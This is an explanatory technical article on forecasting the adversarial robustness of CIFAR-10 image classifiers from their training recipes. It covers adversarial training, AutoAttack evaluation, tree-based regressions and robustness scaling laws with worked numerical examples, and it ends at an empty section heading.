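# Predicting the adversarial robustness of untried training configurations from their hyperparameters

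## What is being predicted, and from which design choices

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. For image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. The main defense is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images, and it takes many times more computation than ordinary training. Before each run, the developer chooses hyperparameters such as the size of the network, the loss it minimizes, and how hard to attack the training images. The full list for one run is its training configuration, or recipe. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, made what was to their knowledge the first attempt to predict a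 finished network's robustness directly from its recipe.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Classifiers label nearly all of the clean test images correctly but do far worse under attack. The best published accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% over about six years, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, and much of that progress came from large and expensive training runs.

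### The attacker and the score

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x that makes the classifier output a wrong label for x + δ. The usual rule on CIFAR-10 limits the L-infinity norm of δ, the largest change to any single pixel value, to 8/255. The attacker may therefore change each of an image's 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors) by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. The threat model consists of this limit and the assumption that the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights.

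Researchers chose the limit assuming that no change within it alters what the picture shows. This assumption mostly holds, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network as no longer fitting their labels. The only human judges, however, were three members of their own team.

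Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general. In practice, people run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so this figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

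### Adversarial training and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the network f, y is the correct label, ε is the perturbation limit, and 𝔼 is the average over the data D. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. In the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the most damaging allowed perturbation of each image. The outer minimum is the trainer's search for weights that keep the average loss low on those worst cases.

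Trainers approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient ∇ at each pixel value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The step uses only the sign, not the gradient's size, so each value moves up or down by the same amount α, typically 2/255. The projection then moves any value that has crossed the limit back to it. For example, if a pixel value is already 7/255 above its original and the gradient there is positive, the step takes it to 9/255 above and the projection returns it to 8/255. After the last step, the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data.

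Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This was their main reason for thinking that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

### Why AutoAttack is the usual measure

PGD has proved a less dependable test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even if a small perturbation would fool it.

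AutoAttack, the proposed remedy, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when the network's output scores are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack alone left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set cut it to 40.22%. Across 49 networks from published defenses, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

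AutoAttack needs no tuning by the user, which makes scores from different laboratories comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, adopted it partly for that reason. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a network that scored 18.5% under AutoAttack but only 7.4% when they gave Square Attack 30 random restarts. A predictor fitted to AutoAttack scores therefore forecasts an upper bound on robust accuracy, though one that is usually close to the best available estimate. Some studies reduce computation by testing with 40 steps of PGD instead, which Bartoldson and colleagues note tends to give figures about one percentage point higher.

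### The design choices

Six design choices recur in attempts to predict robustness. The first is model size, and nearly all of this work uses one family of networks, the WideResNet. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the family and a notation for its size. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each (after the first) ten times as wide as in the original thin design. The number of parameters, or adjustable weights, grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, because widening a layer adds connections on both its input and its output side. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gives 36 million parameters for WideResNet-28-10 and 267 million for WideResNet-70-16.

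The activation function is a nonlinear function that the network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. ReLU returns max(0, x), GELU returns xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and SiLU returns x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For an input of −1, the three return 0, about −0.16 and about −0.27. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) presents GELU as a smoothed ReLU. The corner could matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, as *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues, because the attack and the weight updates both depend on gradients.

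The loss is what training minimizes. Standard adversarial training computes it on the perturbed image alone. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed, adds a penalty to the loss on the clean image:

$$L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

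KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the penalty grows when an attack changes the network's output, regardless of the correct label. Minimizing the penalty pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images. The weight β balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote it as 1/λ and used values of 1 and 6 in their main experiments, while Bartoldson and colleagues used 5.

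Attack steps are the PGD steps the trainer runs on each training image, from one to ten in the studies relevant here. More steps bring the perturbation closer to the worst case but increase the compute each training iteration needs. The term does not include the steps of the attack used to test the finished network.

Weight averaging keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the weights, so training needs memory for both sets. In the exponential moving average (EMA) that these studies use, each update sets the copy to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the current weights, so the copy mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The developer tests and keeps the averaged copy.

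Synthetic training data are images from a generative model. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) train a generative model and a non-robust classifier on the 50,000 real training images. They generate many new images and label them with the classifier. They then train the robust network on a mixture of real and generated images, with a mixing factor that sets the weight of the real ones. The method uses no outside photographs. Debenedetti and colleagues took their one million synthetic images from this work.

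### What a training run costs

Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes gradients. A full backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so an ordinary training iteration takes about as much as three. Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 forward passes for an iteration of TRADES with ten attack steps.

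| Part of one iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, two each | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and perturbed images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes, because it needs gradients only for the image, not the weights, which halves its backward pass. They count the passes in their own code and note that reusing the clean output would save one. Either way, the iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

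Debenedetti and colleagues report that 400 epochs (passes through the training set) of ten-step TRADES took more than 16 days on a machine with four Nvidia V100 GPUs. They give the network as WideResNet-76-10, which may be a slip, since that size is not among those they list for their experiments. Newer chips would shorten the wait, but the factor of nine would remain. Two to five options for each of the six design choices make hundreds of recipes, and these researchers trained 320 networks to cover such a grid. A fitted predictor needs almost no computation to score another recipe. Even a rough one would be worth using if it spared researchers from training a few hopeless recipes.

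### How a predictor works

The predictor is a regression that estimates robust accuracy from the settings of a training configuration. Its data are a table with one row per trained network. "Held-out" can refer to images or configurations. Held-out images are test images that the classifier does not learn from, and they show whether it is robust. Held-out configurations are rows of the table whose scores the researcher hides while fitting the predictor, to test whether it can forecast them. A network can do very well on held-out images even when the predictor badly misjudges its configuration.

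Debenedetti and colleagues decided when to stop each training run by checking the model on a subset of the test images, which could slightly inflate their scores. Gowal and colleagues used a separate validation set for this in their 2020 study.

The most important predictor here is built from decision trees. A decision tree groups rows using a series of yes-or-no tests on their inputs, then predicts the average score of each group. Gradient boosting adds together the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Three rows with invented scores can illustrate this.

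| Recipe | Synthetic data | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | standard | 48 |
| B | no | TRADES | 52 |
| C | yes | TRADES | 59 |

Boosting starts by predicting the average, 53, for every recipe, which leaves errors of −5, −1 and +6. It then fits a tree with a single test to these errors. Splitting on synthetic data puts A and B together (average error −3) and C alone (+6), and the remaining squared errors add up to 8. Splitting on the loss would leave 24.5, so the tree splits on synthetic data. Boosting adds only a fraction of each tree's output to the predictions, to avoid fitting noise. With a fraction of one half, the predictions for A, B and C become 51.5, 51.5 and 56.

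The errors are now −3.5, +0.5 and +3, and this time the better split is on the loss, which separates A (−3.5) from B and C (average +1.75). Adding half of each group's average error to its predictions gives 49.75, 52.375 and 56.875. All three are closer to the true scores than the starting average was, though B's prediction has gone from slightly below its true score to slightly above it. Further trees would remove most of the remaining error.

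The same two trees also forecast 54.25 (53 + 3 − 1.75) for a recipe that nobody has trained, synthetic data with the standard loss. This forecast assumes that the two effects add. Trees with several tests in a row can represent effects that depend on each other, if the table has rows that reveal the dependence. Debenedetti and colleagues used 50 trees with up to five tests in a row. Deeper trees still do not help with values outside the table, because a tree's output is constant beyond its last split. A network twice as large as any in the table gets the same forecast as the largest one there, if the other settings match.

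## The case for a regression on the training recipe

A developer who has trained many robust networks can guess how the next one will do by recalling how similar recipes turned out, without a theory of why TRADES or a wider network helps. A regression does the same thing with hundreds of recipes at once. The recipe contains everything the developer decides, so two runs of the same recipe differ only by chance, for example in their random starting weights. If chance has little effect on robust accuracy, then robust accuracy is nearly a function of the recipe, and a regression with enough examples can approximate that function without anyone knowing its form.

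How many examples are enough is an empirical question. The work of Debenedetti and colleagues suggests that a few hundred will do.

### The 320 networks

Their experiment crossed six design choices:

| Design choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet size | 28-10, 34-10, 34-20, 70-16 | 4 |
| Activation function | ReLU, GELU | 2 |
| Loss | standard adversarial training, TRADES | 2 |
| Attack steps | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 | 5 |
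| Schedule | 100 epochs without EMA, 400 epochs with EMA | 2 |
| Synthetic images | none, one million | 2 |

The options multiply to 320, which is the number of networks they trained, so each combination evidently appears once.

A grid like this suits a regression better than a leaderboard does. Published networks tend to differ in several ways at once, because a laboratory that tries a new loss may also use a larger network and more data. This makes it hard to determine by regression which change helped. In the grid, 160 networks use TRADES and 160 do not, and the two halves match in every other setting.

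The schedule is an exception. Debenedetti and colleagues used EMA in every 400-epoch run but in no 100-epoch run, because they considered 100 epochs too short for averaging to help. Their EMA input therefore also indicates whether a model was trained for four times as long.

A forward pass through the largest network (266 million parameters) takes 7.4 times as much compute as one through the smallest. The long schedule quadruples the compute, and ten attack steps take between four and five times as much as one. The most demanding recipe therefore needs more than a hundred times as much compute as the least demanding. The whole grid took more than ten thousand GPU hours, an average of more than 31 per network.

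### One recipe through the predictor

The predictor's six inputs are the choices in the table above. Size is entered as the number of parameters, and schedule as whether the run used EMA. The predictor doesn't use the network's weights or any measurement from training. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted it to a random 70% of the recipes (224) and held out the other 96.

One recipe combines WideResNet-70-16, GELU, TRADES, ten attack steps, the long schedule and synthetic data. Its row in the predictor's data is (266 million parameters, GELU, TRADES, 10, yes, yes). The network trained with this recipe scored 59.92% under AutoAttack, so a forecast from that row should come close to that score.

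Suppose this recipe is among the 96. Its forecast starts at the average score of the 224 fitted recipes, say 50%. Each tree then applies up to five tests in a row. The first tree might test for synthetic data, more than 115 million parameters, TRADES, more than 3.5 attack steps, and EMA, in that order. The recipe passes all five tests, and so do eleven others in the grid, which use either of the two larger networks, either activation function, and five, seven or ten attack steps. About eight of those eleven will be among the fitted recipes.

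If those eight averaged 58%, they scored eight points above the starting point. With a boosting fraction of one tenth, a common default, the first tree raises the forecast to 50.8%. The second tree may use other tests, such as one that separates WideResNet-70-16 from WideResNet-34-20. If every tree fit the whole remaining gap, 50 trees would shrink it to 0.9⁵⁰ of its original size, about half a percent. The forecast therefore ends up near the scores of the most similar fitted recipes, corrected for the settings that differ.

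The thresholds also determine the forecast for values between those in the grid. Trees usually split halfway between neighboring values, so the boundary between two and five attack steps is 3.5. A recipe with three steps then gets the forecast for two, and a recipe with four gets the forecast for five. This approximation is crude, but it does little harm if robust accuracy changes slowly between grid values.

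### How good the forecasts were

Debenedetti and colleagues plot predicted against measured AutoAttack accuracy for the held-out recipes, so perfect forecasts would lie on the diagonal. They conclude from the plot that the predictor forecasts unseen configurations "with high accuracy", but their text does not quantify the error. They expect the result to have broad consequences for more efficient training and for the testing of machine-learning systems.

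How small the error must be depends on what the predictor is used for. The best network in the grid scored 60.14%, 0.22 percentage points above the recipe just described. A predictor with a typical error of one point would be too imprecise to rank the two, but it could still rule out a recipe that would score 50%.

Based on the average GPU time per network in the grid, the 96 held-out runs took about 3,000 GPU hours, and a reliable predictor would have made most of them unnecessary. However, the 224 runs needed to fit it took about 7,000 hours, so a laboratory that only wanted the best recipe in this grid would save at most 30% of its GPU time. The savings grow when other people reuse the data, which Debenedetti and colleagues have made public. Someone else can fit the regression to these data and train only the most promising recipes.

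### Which settings the predictor relied on

A fitted regression can also help a developer decide what to change. Debenedetti and colleagues computed a feature importance score for each of the six inputs. From these scores they "hypothesize" that synthetic data, the training loss and the number of parameters are the main drivers of progress in robustness. Their caution is appropriate because the scores measure how much the predictor used each input, and it takes further argument to show what would happen if a developer changed one.

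Debenedetti and colleagues then looked separately at the networks trained with and without synthetic data. Robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and with EMA when training used no synthetic data, but adding it made these choices matter less and network size matter more. They note that this pattern agrees with the RobustBench leaderboard.

One plausible explanation is overfitting. A network that trains for hundreds of epochs on 50,000 images can start to memorize them, and TRADES and weight averaging may both limit this. A million additional images make memorizing harder and give a large network more to learn from. The experiment does not test this explanation, but the pattern is useful to a developer either way. Someone limited to the original images should focus on the loss and the schedule, while someone with synthetic data has more reason to train a larger network.

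The same study also fits a power law that relates the best robust accuracy to training compute. Such a curve predicts the best accuracy achievable with a given amount of compute, but it gives the same forecast for any two recipes that use equal compute, even if only one of them uses synthetic data. The regression can give those two recipes different forecasts.

### Why trees suit this kind of data

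Most of the inputs are categories, and a value like "TRADES" has no natural position on a numerical scale. Trees handle categories and numbers in the same way, by dividing the recipes into two groups at each split.

An ordinary linear regression would also miss cases where one input's effect depends on another. It gives TRADES a single coefficient, which would average its larger effect without synthetic data and its smaller effect with it. The analyst can add a term for this combination, but six inputs form 15 pairs, and someone has to decide which matter. A tree that splits first on synthetic data can then split on the loss in only one of the two branches.

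Dependencies like this also appear outside the grid. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines robust fine-tuning, which uses adversarial training to adapt a network pretrained on a large collection of images to a new task. The study crosses 40 pretrained networks with two losses, three fine-tuning protocols and six datasets, for 1,440 configurations. TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, and its advantage was clearest in large networks. Starting from an already robust network worked best when compute for fine-tuning was scarce, but it brought limited gains in larger architectures. A predictor that adds a fixed amount of robustness for each choice would get such cases wrong.

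Finally, trees can be fitted without choosing a formula in advance. The best measurement of this benefit comes from language models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected the design choices of 92 openly available models and used gradient-boosted trees to predict their benchmark scores. It compared the trees with always guessing the median score, and with a log-linear formula in the number of parameters and the amount of training text. It also fitted trees to those two inputs alone, which separates the benefit of a flexible fit from the benefit of more inputs. The table gives the average error on held-out models, in percentage points, for five of the benchmarks.

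| Benchmark | Median guess | Formula, two inputs | Trees, two inputs | Trees, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 13.23 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| MMLU (exam questions, five examples given) | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |

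On the math problems and exam questions, most of the gain over the formula came from the flexible shape. On Lambada the shape hardly mattered, and the extra inputs cut the error by 28%. The full set of inputs beat model size and data alone on every benchmark, though sometimes by only about 3%.

These results probably overstate how accurate a forecast made before training would be. Liu and colleagues added inputs one at a time according to how much each lowered the error, which can favor inputs that happen to fit these 92 models. Some inputs also describe text the finished model generates, such as how often it uses question words, and a developer cannot know these before training.

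Liu and colleagues also trained new models of 460 million parameters to check two patterns that their regression had found, a test that the robustness predictor lacks. One pattern was that a moderate share of code in the training text, about 15 to 25%, balances performance on programming and language tasks. The other was that a larger share of web text is associated with lower scores on a test of truthfulness. The new models largely confirmed both patterns, although on one measure of truthfulness a model with 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30%. So a regression on existing models can suggest design choices that hold up in new training runs, at least at this small scale. They also warn that their trees suit model sizes within the range of the 92 models, not larger ones.

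### Predicting how long a network withstands attack

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) also fitted regressions to training settings, but to predict how long a network withstands an attack. Their paper, *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to model how long patients live and engineers to model how long parts last. Here a failure is a wrong label, and time is how long the attack has been computing, so the survival function S(t) is the probability that the network still gives the right label after t seconds of attack.

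Their main tool is the accelerated failure time model, in which each setting stretches or compresses time:

$$S(t \mid x) = S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\varphi(x)}\right), \qquad \varphi(x) = \exp(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_px_p)$$

S₀ is a baseline curve, the x values are the settings, and the b values are coefficients that the regression estimates. If φ is 2, the network has the same chance of lasting two seconds as the baseline has of lasting one. Raising a setting by one unit multiplies the survival time by eᵇ, so a coefficient of 0.18 means about 20% more time. The model is therefore much easier to interpret than 50 trees, but it assumes that the effects of different settings multiply, and it misses other dependencies unless the analyst adds terms for them.

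Meyers and colleagues varied the depth of a ResNet (the family from which the WideResNet descends) from 18 to 152 layers and the training length from 10 to 100 epochs. They combined these settings with six attacks and four defenses that need little computation, such as adding noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, several of the survival models reached a concordance of 0.92 on held-out data. Concordance is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A developer choosing between recipes needs a correct ranking, but concordance does not measure the error in the predicted times.

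Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) kept to a single network architecture in their second study, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, and looked at hardware and cost. They varied the learning rate, batch size (the number of images per weight update), number of epochs and type of GPU. They attacked 100 images per trial with the fast gradient method, which takes a single step where PGD takes many. On held-out data (a fifth or a quarter of the total; both figures appear in the paper), the concordance was 0.83 and the average error in the predicted failure probabilities was about 1%. The number of epochs and the batch size had no visible effect on survival time, and the choice of GPU raised or lowered it by about 20%. They conclude that such models have strong predictive power for untested combinations of hyperparameters and could quickly remove poor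 candidates from a search.

This supports the idea that training settings carry usable information, but it is weak evidence about robust accuracy. In the second study, accuracy under attack fell to random guessing on all three datasets (10% for CIFAR-10). When nearly every network fails, there is hardly any difference in robust accuracy to predict. Attack time still varies, but it depends heavily on the network's speed, because each gradient takes longer to compute on a slower network. Both studies found that the time a network needs to classify an image strongly affects survival, and the first attributes the apparent advantage of deeper networks mainly to this delay.

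The two studies also cover a different kind of training. The first left out adversarial training because it takes too long, so its finding that more epochs tend to increase the failure rate does not contradict the use of 400-epoch schedules in adversarial training. Both regressions also use accuracy on clean images as an input, which is known only after training, so they are better suited to judging a network after a first round of training than to forecasting the robustness of an untried recipe.

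*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, presents the method as a way to reject vulnerable designs early. Its TRASH score divides the training time per image by the expected survival time, the time an attack is expected to need to succeed. If training takes six milliseconds per image and the expected survival time is two, the score is 3. Meyers and colleagues would discard any design that scores above 1, because training takes longer per image than a successful attack. The rule can spare a developer further work on a hopeless network, but it cannot rank two adversarially trained networks by robust accuracy.

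### Adding a little training to the forecast

If predictions from the recipe alone are too imprecise, a developer can also train the model briefly and predict from the early results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for language models. It trains a neural network to forecast a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its errors on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fitted logistic formula. It also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data. This is further evidence that a learned predictor can beat a fixed formula, though this one can only make a forecast once a run is under way.

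In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) explored 19,208 configurations of three image-classification networks, using 50,000 GPU hours, or about 2.6 per configuration. Results from adversarial training methods that need little compute correlated highly with results from methods that need more. A developer could therefore try many recipes with a low-compute method and run only the best ones in full.

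A low-compute score of this kind could also serve as a seventh input to a regression like that of Debenedetti and colleagues, where it might pick up the influence of settings that their six inputs omit. There is reason to expect such influence, because in experiments by Mendes and colleagues, choosing separate hyperparameters for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training cut the error on attacked images by up to 43%. However, every new recipe would then need a short training run before anyone could predict its robustness.

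## The case for a formula in model size, data size and data quality

A regression on the training recipe doesn't provide a general rule for how performance changes as networks and datasets grow. A scaling law does, using a fitted formula that predicts performance from quantities like model size, data size or compute. Developers of large language models fit scaling laws to small training runs and use them to plan large ones.

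The scaling law of Debenedetti and colleagues has compute as its only input. They divided the compute range of their 320 networks into 19 equal bins, picked the network with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law to these:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{compute}^{\alpha}$$

The fitted exponent α is 0.01, so using ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity cost and carbon emissions have an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute multiplies both by almost nine. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that scaling up compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to gain robustness.

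The curve accounts for 76% of the variation among the selected networks (R² = 0.76), but its constants are too coarse for exact forecasts, and only its growth rate is usable. An exponent that rounds to 0.01 could lie anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015, so tenfold compute could raise a score of 60% to anything from 60.7% to 62.1%. The constant C, 50.86, doesn't work if compute is counted in single operations. Even the smallest run in the grid took more than 10¹⁷ operations, for which the formula would give at least 75%, but the best network scored 60.14%.

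The law also has no upper limit, so it eventually predicts robust accuracy above 100%, though from 60% that would take some 22 tenfold increases in compute. It also gives the same prediction for all recipes that use equal compute, although Debenedetti and colleagues note that robust accuracy grew considerably faster with compute when training used synthetic images. This suggests that the formula should include data as a separate variable.

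### One recipe at many scales

Bartoldson and colleagues built such a formula by varying the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of those images. Every run used ten attack steps, the TRADES loss, SiLU activations and EMA. The only other settings that changed were the learning rate and batch size, which they chose for each dataset size in a preliminary search.

The eight networks were WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The images came from seven generators, each with a different Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far synthetic images are from real ones. Five are the same diffusion model, EDM, which turns noise into an image over a number of steps and produces worse images with fewer steps. The last column shows how each generator entered the main formula.

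| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Largest dataset, millions of images | Role in the main formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 30 | left out (poor fit) |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 30 | test |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 100 | quality constants |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 30 | quality constants |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 100 | quality constants |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | 100 | test |
| DG | 1.65 | 100 | all other constants |

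Each generator supplied datasets of 5, 10 and 30 million images, and four of them also supplied datasets of 70 and 100 million. Pairing each dataset with each of the eight networks gives 232 combinations. Networks trained on each image once, apart from a few accidental repeats, so dataset size also determines the length of training.

Compute in these runs is very close to 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The usual figure for language models is 6 × N × D, with D in tokens (word fragments). The factor is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because the attack multiplies the compute per iteration by nine.

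### The best network for a given budget

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their data in three ways. Approach 1 takes the network with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fits power laws to the loss, N and D of these networks. With PFGM++ images, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27. A developer with poor images should therefore put most of any extra compute into a larger network.

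Approach 1 needs a separate fit for each generator, so it can't forecast the result of using a new one. Approach 2 handles all qualities with one formula. It starts from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022 for language models, in their study of the model Chinchilla, and lets two of its constants depend on FID:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

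L is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images under 40 steps of PGD. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. (α, β and ε are fitted exponents here, not the step size, TRADES weight and perturbation limit.)

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Since ε is positive, worse images raise the floor. They also shrink the data term because ζ is negative, so adding more of them helps less.

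### A worked forecast

Take the largest network (316 million parameters) and 100 million images from the best generator, whose FID is 1.65.

- The size term is 6.69 / 316,000,000^0.24, or 0.061.
- B′ is 9.89 × 2.65^−0.28 = 7.53, which makes the data term 7.53 / 100,000,000^0.23, or 0.109.
- The floor is 0.48 × 2.65^0.16, or 0.561.

The predicted loss is the sum, 0.731. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which fits their DG networks with R² = 0.98. For this loss, the line predicts 71.0% accuracy under PGD, or roughly 70% under AutoAttack.

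The same constants show what each change to this configuration should bring.

| Change | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 71.0% |
| Twice the parameters | 0.721 | 71.7% |
| Twice the images | 0.715 | 72.2% |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and images | 0.691 | 74.0% |
| Perfect images (FID 0) | 0.684 | 74.5% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
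| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The floor makes up more than three quarters of the loss in the first row, and only better images can lower it. Perfect images would help slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute. For that increase, the compute-only law of Debenedetti and colleagues predicts a rise from 71.0% to 72.6%, about half the gain that this formula predicts. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that much of the extra compute in their grid went into repeated passes over the same images and more attack steps.

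The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. At the optimum, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in images. The best number of parameters, N, therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), and the best number of images, D, grows as compute to the power α/(α + β). Bartoldson and colleagues estimate these exponents at 0.48 and 0.52, so networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. The loss changes fairly little near the optimum. A network half the optimal size, trained for longer, reaches the same loss with only about 10% more compute, and it takes less compute to run after training.

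### When more images stop helping

Approach 2 fits poorly once the images with an FID of 35.54 are included. Approach 3 therefore puts a limit on what more images can do:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \varepsilon\log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

As D grows, B/D shrinks towards zero, but the FID term beside it does not. Once B/D is much smaller than that term, adding images hardly changes the loss. With the constants that Bartoldson and colleagues report for this formula, going from 5 to 30 million images lowers the loss by about 0.08 with the best generator and by only 0.005 with the worst. For good images, the added complexity makes little difference to the prediction. In the worked example, Approach 3 gives a loss of 0.737 and an accuracy of 70.5%, half a percentage point below Approach 2.

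### How the formula did on new configurations

Bartoldson and colleagues left two generators out of the fit of Approach 2 and compared its predictions with the results. They report accurate predictions for both, but show them only in a plot and give no error figure. PFGM++ was an easy test because its FID of 1.76 lies between two values used in the fit. EDM with six steps was a harder one because its FID of 14.26 is about twice the highest value in the fit. The quality terms therefore work somewhat beyond the FID range they were fitted on, though evidently not as far as 35.54.

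They also trained new networks at sizes chosen using the three approaches. All three implied that the best earlier standard WideResNet, with 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network of 79 million parameters trained with the same compute reached 71.59%. The best new run, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%. Another network reached 71.7% without any real training images.

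These runs mainly confirm the advice to train smaller networks on more data. The best one also provides a rough check of the formula's predictions. For its 366 million parameters, 500 million images and FID of 1.65, Approach 2 predicts 73.6% accuracy under PGD, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack. This is about one point too low, a small error for a dataset five times larger than any in the fit. The training data may explain part of the difference, since this run added one real image for every seven synthetic ones and the runs used to fit the formula included no real images.

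The success of the 79-million-parameter network, the formula's best-known recommendation, is surprising because the formula had not been fitted to runs of that kind. Bartoldson and colleagues had dropped all runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because small networks trained on so much good data did worse than the formula predicted. This rule removes 12 of the 40 DG runs that determine the main constants, but restoring the dropped runs changes the constants only slightly (E goes from 0.48 to 0.49, for example).

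The formula also omits most of the training recipe. The loss, the activation function and the number of attack steps never varied, so it can't predict the effect of using standard adversarial training, ReLU or five attack steps. The regression on 320 networks covers those choices, but it has only two data settings, zero or one million synthetic images.

### The 90% ceiling

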